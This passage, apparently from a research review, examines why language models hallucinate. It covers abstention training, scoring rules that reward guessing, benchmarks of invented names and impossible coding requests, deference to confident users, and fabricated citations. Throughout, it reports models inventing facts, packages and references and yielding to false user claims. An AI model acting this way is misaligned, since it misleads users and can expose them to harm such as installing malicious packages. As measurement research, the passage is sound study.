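This suggests that teaching a model new facts in post-training can do more harm than good. But unfamiliar questions can also teach a model when to abstain, so developers need not delete all of them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions come to resemble the responses it was fine-tuned to give to other unfamiliar questions. The model makes up specific dates and names if those responses contained such details, and says "I don't know" if that was the response it was trained on.

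To use this finding, a developer needs to know which questions are unfamiliar to their particular model. A set of "I don't know" examples that suits one model would teach a better-informed model to withhold correct answers. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers addressed this in post-training by looking for questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly, and training it to refuse them.

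Kazei found that Llama 3.2 3B had a stronger and more general internal signal of whether its answer would be correct than Qwen or Gemma did. On two sets of trivia questions, a classifier reading Llama's internal state beat predictions based only on the question's text by 21 to 25 points. When Kazei trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. The extra step in post-training may be responsible, but the models also differ in their data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

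Google has used a similar approach. Ferrando and colleagues cite its report that examples encouraging refusals improved Gemma 2's factuality scores. The effect can be far from complete, since Galeone and colleagues measured a 70% fabrication rate in the smallest Gemma 2 assistant.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Developers choose models and training methods partly by test scores. Most tests measure the share of correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists despite the many methods that reduce it.

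Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being correct can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

if it answers. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means that *p* must be greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If *t* stands for this threshold, the penalty that produces it is

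*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with 80% confidence should then answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Even picking one of 365 birthdays at random scores an average of about 0.003 points, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They looked at ten popular tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

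Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead a developer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it would rank below o4-mini because its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how accuracy affects the case for a simple method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The table shows the results for four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

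| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least a quarter as bad as a correct one is good. For Gemini, which had the worst ratio of the four models, a wrong answer would have to be a little over half as bad. Judged by accuracy alone, however, every model did worse with the check.

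### Telling the model how wrong answers count

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

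Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, a model has to guess how cautious the grader wants it to be. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone, so no single penalty suits both. Stating the penalty also lets the same test measure whether a model adjusts to it, by asking each question several times with different penalties.

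When the team did this with the same four models, stating the rule was enough to improve some scores considerably. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. It also helped with no penalty, which removes the conflict with accuracy, but there the team used a version that picked the better of the two answers, because the question told the models never to abstain.

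The models did not follow the rule well. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the check. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Following the rule requires a model to estimate its chance of being right, and these models evidently overestimated theirs.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty for wrong answers but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. A test that penalizes wrong answers without announcing it would be closer to real use, though somebody would still have to decide how large the penalty for each error should be.

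Grading every response as correct, wrong or an abstention also leaves out useful replies in between, such as "I would guess 1923, but check the newsletter". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, also objects that penalties don't account for how a model divides its probability among the possible responses. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a 45% probability, but one gives 40% to "I don't know" and the other gives 40% to a particular wrong answer. If each gives its most likely response, they get the same score, although the second is much closer to hallucinating. Burns proposes a score based on the whole distribution.

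Another weakness is that the experiment only involved prompting finished models. It shows that a useful method looks bad when scored by accuracy and good when scored with a stated penalty, but not how much less a model would hallucinate if developers had trained and selected it using tests that state a penalty from the beginning.

### Knowledge and abstention are separate abilities

Some tests already penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer and a threshold of 50%, meaning that answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely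 to be correct.

The test also reports a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Suppose a model answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 50. Its hallucination rate is 20/70, or 29%, although it answers only 20% of the questions wrongly.

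In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the most accurate model on the test, with 57% in Artificial Analysis' results. According to the website Live in the Future, its hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten, which is the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than a third of all the questions. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the same Artificial Analysis results, at 17%.

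In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in accuracy with 79% and in the main score with 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Since it doesn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate must be between 50% and 65%.

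Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest main scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini answers at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. It gives fewer correct answers than Claude, but it gives wrong answers to no more than about 4% of all questions, a third of Claude's share.

Which of them is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Claude's results would give it 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 points. If it loses 9 points, they would give it −29, which is worse than never answering. A model told about the higher penalty might abstain more, so these calculations only describe Claude's behavior under the test's conditions.

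A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

The test's first results showed the same split. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a main score of 13, mostly because of its accuracy. Only four of the 40 models tested by then had given more correct answers than wrong ones. A year later, the best score has risen to 67, even though the questions are harder.

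Hallucination rates are also hard to compare between models, because each rate covers only the questions that model fails to answer correctly, and these are harder for a model that knows more. A well-informed model may know enough about the subject of most questions it misses to produce a plausible wrong answer, while a small model may not recognize the subject at all, which makes it easier to abstain. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found with Karpathy, whose name was familiar enough to produce an answer.

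### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Thinking makes many answers more accurate, but the training that teaches models to think could also make them less likely to abstain. This training often uses problems with answers that a program can check, and rewards only correct answers. A model that abstains gets no reward, so the training encourages guessing, just as a test that counts only accuracy does.

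Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such an effect in *AbstentionBench*. They collected 20 sets of questions that a model should decline or query, because nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, or it leaves out necessary information. Among the 20 models they tested, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

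Many of these questions are unrelated to thin coverage. A mathematics problem with a missing number is impossible to solve however often similar problems appear in the training data, and a model has to notice that something is missing. A model trained on thousands of solvable problems may have learned to treat problems as solvable. It might then invent the missing number, much as it might invent a founding date for a society that doesn't exist.

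Newer models suggest that developers can avoid the problem. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Grok 4.20's low rate on AA-Omniscience also came from its reasoning version. These results show that a model can reason before it answers and still abstain on most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the developers also changed other things, and AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers.

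## How framing changes the answer when coverage is held fixed

To isolate the effect of framing, researchers have to keep the subject the same and change only the question. They can't do this by comparing requests for recent and classic references, because those also differ in coverage.

The wording or format of a request can push a model toward inventing a founding date for the Marlowe Guild of Tidal Clockmakers. "When was the guild established?" presupposes that the guild exists. If a user writes "I'm certain the guild dates from 1740", the model may defer to them. A program may also require the model to fill in the founding year, with no option to answer "I don't know".

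Each cause implies a different remedy. If the error comes from the question's presupposition, the model should do better when the user asks whether the guild exists. If it comes from deference to the user, a less confident user should get a better answer. If it comes from the format, adding "unknown" to the permitted entries should help.

### Questions about things that do not exist

PhantomBench tests presupposition most directly. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 technical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. The basic questions are whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as abstaining or not. Saying that there is no such thing counted as abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model did not abstain.

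Six of the 23 models tested, all small and open, answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence, 22.0% about date, 28.7% about place and 33.4% about meaning. The table shows some results for a sample of 1,060 invented terms, as percentages of each kind of question.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where did it begin? |
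|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 4.1% of the terms as real when asked directly, but answered 72.7% of the questions about where they came from. For at least two thirds of the terms, it described the origin of a term it had not accepted as real.

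Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. A question about a term's date presupposes that the term exists at least as much as a question about its meaning does, yet most models hallucinated less on dates. Llama 3.1 8B almost never gave a date, although it accepted 14% of the terms as real. Gemma 3 12B also raises the averages a lot. The other five models tested on the full set averaged 10.2% on existence and 11.1% on dates, so a presupposition alone made little difference to them.

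Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning are riskier because they allow a wider range of answers. Such answers can also be partly worked out from the term itself. Someone who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation can guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would be if it existed. Under the judge's instructions, such a guess counts as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact.

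A model has some reason to take a presupposition seriously, because people who ask when something began are usually asking about real things. Suppose that 99% of "when" questions and 50% of "does it exist" questions concern real things, and that a model finds 5% of real names and 90% of invented ones unfamiliar. With these made-up numbers, an unfamiliar name has an 85% chance of being real in a "when" question, but only a 5% chance in a question about existence. A model that has learned such patterns would treat the two questions differently. But even an 85% chance that something exists is no evidence of when it began, so the model should still abstain on the date.

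### What makes a model more likely to play along

Larger models did not reliably resist the presupposition. Llama 3.3 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on the direct question but was nearly twice as likely to explain what an invented term means. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. When Qwen 3 models were asked where an invented event took place or an invented work was set, the hallucination rate fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion.

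Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, also a medical model, did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). Texts about real diseases or laws don't necessarily teach a model to recognize invented ones.

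More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS 20B. Its rate on questions about where terms came from fell from 72.7% at the low reasoning level to 43.9% at the medium level. However, Jung and Gonen left out responses that reached the length limit before finishing. The model finished nearly all of its responses at the low level but only about a quarter at the medium level, so the two rates cover different sets of questions, and the improvement could be smaller or larger than it looks.

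The lowest rates may partly reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more on real concepts that appear at least 500 times in the corpus. Some of those abstentions are reasonable, since a common concept may have no particular date or place of origin.

PhantomBench counts some true answers as hallucinations and misses some false statements in abstentions. If a model silently answers about a similar real thing, the response counts as a hallucination even if the answer is true. Jung and Gonen estimate that close variants of real names add at most 0.45 percentage points to the average rate, but they could not measure looser substitutions. They also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included something false or nonexistent. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral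 7B said that this was not a widely known incident, then described a made-up collision at Los Angeles airport.

Few users will ask about invented concepts such as the Octave of Florian, so the results matter mainly if models respond to rare real concepts in the same way. To check this, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for real concepts that appear at most 15 times in the corpus, but at only 0.306 with those for common concepts. The abstentions on invented and rare concepts also took similar forms, for example responses that expressed uncertainty or suggested the user had made a typo.

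This makes invented names a reasonable substitute for rare real ones when studying when models abstain. But they can't be used to measure the hallucination rate for rare real things, because some answers about those will be right. For example, the beekeepers' society has a founding date, so a model's answer might be correct.

### Software requests that cannot be met

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ran a similar test on programming. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some of the requests name a code package that nobody has published, and others break a mathematical rule. Another 91 requests differed slightly and could be satisfied.

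The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled name. The models refused only once in 1,547 responses to the solvable requests.

One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest, supplied installation commands, several options and a security tip. A fabrication like this can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

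Models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but fabricated code for invented JavaScript packages 94% of the time. One possible reason is that an invented name can look more ordinary than a misspelled one. In PhantomBench, too, names that resembled real ones were slightly more likely to produce hallucinations, perhaps because a partly familiar name can activate the known-entity features that suppress abstention. But the comparison with misspellings is imperfect, because a model can correct a misspelled name, while the only right response to an invented package is to say that it doesn't exist.

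Model size helped much more with some impossible requests than with others. For algorithms and systems that theory rules out, the hallucination rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. For invented packages, features and other software, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This fits the difference between derivable tasks and arbitrary facts. A model can work out that a program needs more memory than the user allows, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether a package with a plausible name exists.

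### Orders, questions and social pressure

Dasu and colleagues also put each request into one of ten templates. Requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example" had a hallucination rate of 64%, and those that began "We're modernizing a service and need to" had a rate of 63%. The rate was 44% for "Quick question, how do I" and 43% for "I'm learning [language] and want to". The team concludes that models comply more when a request sounds like approved, routine work than when it sounds like an open question.

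Presupposition doesn't explain this difference well, because "How do I use this package?" presupposes that the package exists just as much as an order to use it does. Deference to authority doesn't seem to explain it either, because "My tech lead asked me to" produced a middling rate of 56%, and mentioning a deadline produced 52%. Another possible cause is the expected form of the answer. Someone requesting a documentation example expects finished code, while a learner asking a question expects an explanation, which has more room for a correction. Dasu and colleagues did not test this separately.

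The comparison of templates is also weaker than the one in PhantomBench because each request appeared in only one template, so some templates may have received harder requests by chance. The difference between the documentation template and the two templates with the lowest rates is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. The order of the templates stayed the same when the team adjusted for the type of request. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the adjustment doesn't account for differences between requests of the same type.

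Differences between prompts accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models for 15%, so replacing a model may help less than one would expect. Thirty-three of the 270 prompts led at least 16 of the 17 models to hallucinate. The 34% includes everything about a prompt, such as which package it names, not only its framing.

In 19% of the hallucinations, the model generated a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then generated the code anyway. A hidden presupposition does not easily explain these failures, because the problem was already explicit in the output.

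### Suggesting an answer when the facts are in the prompt

In both of these tests, the model lacked information it could not look up. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. Its cases come from law, medicine, finance and simulated robot tasks. In one legal case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the filing. The model has to choose the legal category, and the expected answer is "courts". One version of the question suggests this answer ("Is this a courts question?"), and another suggests a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?").

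In the study, nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters scored between 55% and 62% on multiple-choice questions with neutral wording. Suggesting the right answer raised their scores to 70–90%. With a wrong suggestion, they scored 48–62%, and seven of the nine did worse than with neutral wording.

These scores combine several kinds of framing that had very different effects. When the question named a wrong option without giving a supporting reason, the nine models averaged about 44%. When a neutral question came with evidence chosen to favor a wrong option, they averaged 74%. With both, they averaged 47%. The wording of the question therefore caused nearly all of the drop in scores. But the models scored higher with one-sided evidence than on the neutral question, so that evidence can't have been very misleading. A more persuasive premise might lower scores further.

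Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to false presuppositions in the questions and distinguish it from a tendency to seek the user's approval, but their evidence doesn't clearly separate the two. "Is this a consumer question?" suggests an answer without presupposing it, and a model that tends to say yes would make many of the same errors. On the yes-or-no questions, models were generally more accurate when the correct answer was yes.

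The answer format may also have contributed. The models could generate at most 8 tokens for a yes-or-no answer and 16 for a multiple-choice one, which left no room for reasoning or objections. This matters in the legal example because a lawyer could reasonably say that a dispute with a shop concerns both consumers and courts.

The models' average accuracy on individual yes-or-no questions was 52–61%, when guessing would give 50%. No model answered every yes-or-no version of a case correctly, but that is a strict test. Each case had about 63 versions on average, and a model with a 99% chance of answering each one correctly would get all 63 right only 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

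Larger models were better at rejecting a wrong suggestion. When the question gave no reason to support the suggestion, accuracy rose from 34% for Llama 3.1 8B to 61% for the 70B version, and from 29% to 48% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Size seems to help more when the prompt contains the information needed to reject the suggestion than when the model has to recognize that something doesn't exist.

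### Confident users

Deference is easier to isolate when the user states the false claim openly. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on false or controversial claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, urban legends and invented diseases. Some messages were tentative ("Could it be true that..."), and others were confident ("I firmly believe that..."). When the user sounded confident, ten of the models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by as much as 15%.

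Some of the confident messages changed more than the user's tone. One attributed the claim to friends who are scientists at prestigious universities, which, if true, is a reason to take it more seriously. Another began "You know," and stated the claim without asking whether it was correct. The tentative versions mostly asked for the model's opinion, which makes a correction a more natural response. The 15% may therefore partly reflect the cited authority and the lack of a question, as well as the confident tone.

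*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) separated deference from missing knowledge by using only facts that a model had already given correctly in response to two different wordings. A simulated user then disputed the answer in up to four messages, first contradicting it, then asserting a particular false answer, then insisting on it, and finally citing an authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases. In a new conversation, it answered 267 of those 300 questions correctly, so it usually still had access to the fact.

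The larger Qwen 3.5 models adopted the false answer less often, with the rate falling from 90% of cases at 2 billion parameters to 55% at 9 billion. All of these models are small, and the exact rates depend heavily on how the challenge is worded. When Dutta and colleagues tried 12 other single-message challenges, the models adopted the false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often, on average, than with the standard challenge.

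*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes that models defer to users because they give users' assertions too much weight as evidence. A more common explanation is that post-training rewards models for pleasing users, but the paper reports that models also deferred when no approval was at stake. Models revised their answers in response to outside sources too, and more so when the source seemed better supported. Some of the same internal components affected both behaviors.

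If so, deference and presupposition may have a similar cause, since a model could also treat "When was the guild established?" as evidence that the guild exists. The two are especially hard to separate on matters of opinion. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that six models shifted their answers on moral judgments, preferences and debates when a question presupposed a stance. The presupposition added no facts or arguments, only a sign of how confident the user was.

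But some evidence suggests that they remain partly separate. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added models that think before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better with leading questions or subtle false premises. Thinking may help a model evaluate a claim stated directly, while a presupposition directs its attention elsewhere. Giskard did not isolate the effect of thinking, and the newer models also differ in their training.

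### Short answers and required fields

Phare also tested the effect of asking for short answers. Many of the questions came from satirical articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won an election. A model answered Italy and invented a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false premises in such questions, by up to 20%.

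Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a correction usually takes more words than a false answer. This is plausible, but a correction such as "No country has such a plan" fits most length limits. A request for brevity makes correction harder without preventing it, and may also make an answer that challenges the question seem unhelpful.

The results for individual models suggest that brevity and a confident user cause different problems. The table counts models by whether each change had a significant effect.

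| | Worse with short answers | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse with confident users** | 6 | 4 |
| **No significant change** | 5 | 2 |

If the two weaknesses were unrelated, we would expect about 6.5 of the 17 models to have both, and six did. All three Claude models did worse with short answers but not with confident users, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. These results are only suggestive because the sample is small and the two tests used different questions, but they are hard to explain if deference causes both effects.

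Asking for a fixed number of items might also encourage a model to invent some. One PhantomBench question asks for the three entities most similar to an invented term. Jung and Gonen did not compare it with a version that lets the model list fewer, so their results can't show whether the number itself matters.

Software often has stricter requirements. Models can use external tools, such as a booking system, by filling in a set of values. Dora gives the example of a tool that needs a first name, surname and age when the user has given only the names. The model should ask for the age, but it may invent one, even though the user has made no false claim for it to defer to. Le Jeune and colleagues found that leaving out a value reduced accuracy more than adding irrelevant information or requiring a unit conversion. In Giskard's later tests, reasoning helped little with tool use.

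The clearest evidence about format comes from *PhantomFill* (2026), which gave models questions that could not be answered from the input. Models responded in free text, in a form that allowed "unknown" as an entry, or in a form whose required fields had no such option. With the last format, all nine open models and GPT-5.5 had a fabrication rate of 100%. This rate reflects the form more than the models, because a model that has to choose between "positive" and "negative" can't abstain without breaking the instructions.

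Whether GPT-5.5 invented an answer depended on what the field accepted. When it had to choose an overall customer sentiment from a fixed list, it invented one in 20 of 20 trials. When a required field for customer quotes accepted any text, it invented no quotes in 20 trials and wrote disclaimers instead.

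## Citations and case law, where coverage and framing vary together

PhantomBench changes the question while keeping the subject the same, but in ordinary use coverage and framing tend to change together. An engineering student who asks for recent papers on timber joints wants papers that few documents mention, and the request presupposes that they exist. If the model invents one, the cause could be the sparse coverage, the framing, or a combination that does more harm than either would alone.

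References are well suited to studying coverage and framing together because a paper or court decision either exists or doesn't, and public databases list most of them. They also range in coverage from classics to conference papers that hardly anyone has mentioned.

### When two causes interact

Coverage and framing interact if the effect of one depends on the other, for example if a leading request raises the hallucination rate more for thinly covered subjects than for well covered ones. "More" can mean more percentage points or a larger multiple, and the two measures can give different answers, as these invented rates show.

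| | Neutral request | Leading request | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |
| Thinly covered | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |

The leading request raises the risk more than three times as much where coverage is thin if the increase is measured in percentage points, but half as much if it is measured as a ratio. Both measures are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A library that wants to know how many false references to expect needs the difference, because the overall risk *R* is a sum over requests. Switching 100 requests from neutral to leading adds 20 hallucinations on thinly covered subjects and 6 on well covered ones. A researcher who suspects that framing multiplies the risk by a constant factor needs the ratio.

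Ratios also depend on which outcome we count. For the thinly covered subjects, hallucinations double from 20% to 40%, while all other answers fall by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. For the well covered ones, hallucinations quadruple from 2% to 8%, but other answers fall only from 98% to 92%. The effect of framing therefore appears worse for well covered subjects if we compare ratios of hallucinations, but worse for thinly covered subjects if we compare ratios of other answers.

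If the same change of wording raises the hallucination rate for one kind of subject and lowers it for another, every measure shows an interaction, so the choice of measure no longer matters.

### Classic papers and recent ones

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, varied both the field and the framing of requests for references. Ten models answered requests on about 100 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedical research, and language processing and AI. The "seminal" version of each request asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the "recent" version asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The models answered each request three times without access to search. Naser instructed them to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed.

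A program looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference counted as hallucinated if it scored below 80, as 41.7% of the 69,557 references did. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

It also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Requests for recent papers had a rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for seminal ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 points for GPT-5-mini up to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

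These results are consistent with differences in training coverage. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. The real papers that the models listed were also unusually well cited, with a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with Naser's estimate of 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields.

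### What the framing rates cover

Both framing rates are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate must also include other references with a lower rate. Those references probably come from requests in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to pick five and add none. Models seldom need to invent references when they can copy them from a list, which would explain the lower rate.

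The design allows a rough check. Judging by the numbers of topics and repetitions, about half of the 12,120 requests for references probably came with a list. If the models gave eight references from memory and five from a list, 62% of the references would be from memory. At an average rate of about 65%, these would account for 40 of the 41.7 points, leaving a rate of only about 5% for references picked from a list. However, this reconstruction gives about 43,000 references from memory, whereas the reported test statistic fits only about 23,000 if the two framings had equal shares. The framing rates may therefore describe only some of the answers from memory.

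Naser concludes that the field affects hallucination more than the framing does, based on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.193 for field and 0.115 for framing. But the calculation for framing divides by all 69,557 references. Two equal groups with rates of 55.0% and 74.1% have an association of 0.20, so framing may matter about as much as field.

The strict threshold also raises every hallucination rate. Suppose a model cites a real paper with the right authors and year but omits the subtitle, giving only six of the title's ten words. The title earns 36 points and the rest 40, so the reference scores 76 and counts as hallucinated. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of them were real. Of 75 references from the group that counted as hallucinated, 8 were real.

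Accepting every reference that scores at least 65 lowers the overall rate to 17.4%, or about 17% after correcting for the errors found in the two samples. The differences between models also shrink, with rates now running from 9.3% to 23.8%. GPT-5-nano falls from second place to fifth, while Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second, with a rate of 11.8% instead of 33.5%.

The gap between recent and seminal requests might shrink too, because many recent papers exist both as a preprint and as a journal article, sometimes with different titles and years, which makes near misses more likely. A large part of the gap could still be real, but 55.0% and 74.1% are poor estimates of how many papers the models made up. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because "recent" changes which papers the user wants.

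Testing whether the effect of framing varies by field would require a rate for each of the eight combinations of field and framing, but Naser reports fields and framings separately. The gap between framings could plausibly be narrower in AI, where many of the most cited papers appeared after 2020, than in structural engineering, where the classics are older. The rates for individual models don't resolve the question either, because the comparison depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12% to 24% and Llama 4 Scout's from 60% to 84%, Scout's would have risen by more percentage points, but GPT-5-mini's would have doubled while Scout's grew by a factor of 1.4.

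Naser also told the models to explain each topic without citing any papers, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication and that models have no inherent tendency to produce it. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. A user who asks an open question without mentioning references might still get some.

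### Adding a date range to the same question

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) separated some of these influences by asking four models the same 144 questions in five ways. The basic version asked for a paragraph with five references. Another added a date range, typically the last five years. The table shows the share of references that a database search confirmed as real.

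| Model | Basic request | With a date range | Drop | Share of the basic rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 26 points | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 22 points | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 8 points | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 6 points | 16% |

With the date range, Claude Sonnet had the largest drop in points but the smallest proportional drop. The two small models couldn't lose many points because they gave so few real references to begin with. About 99% of their references failed the check, so their smaller point drops don't show that they handle requests for recent work better.

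Nearly all the references, including those to papers that don't exist, had dates within the requested range, with at most 2.7% outside it for any model. The models could follow the instruction about the year far more easily than they could recall a paper from that year, so checking that a list follows the instructions would not reveal that some of the papers don't exist.

Another version of the request asked for the same kinds of papers but told the models not to claim access to memorized training documents, an instruction some commercial writing tools also give. GPT-4o's share of real references fell by 6 percentage points and Llama's by 2, while the changes for Claude and Qwen were small enough to be due to chance. The date range had a much larger effect, so most of its harm probably came from shifting the request to papers with little coverage in the training data.

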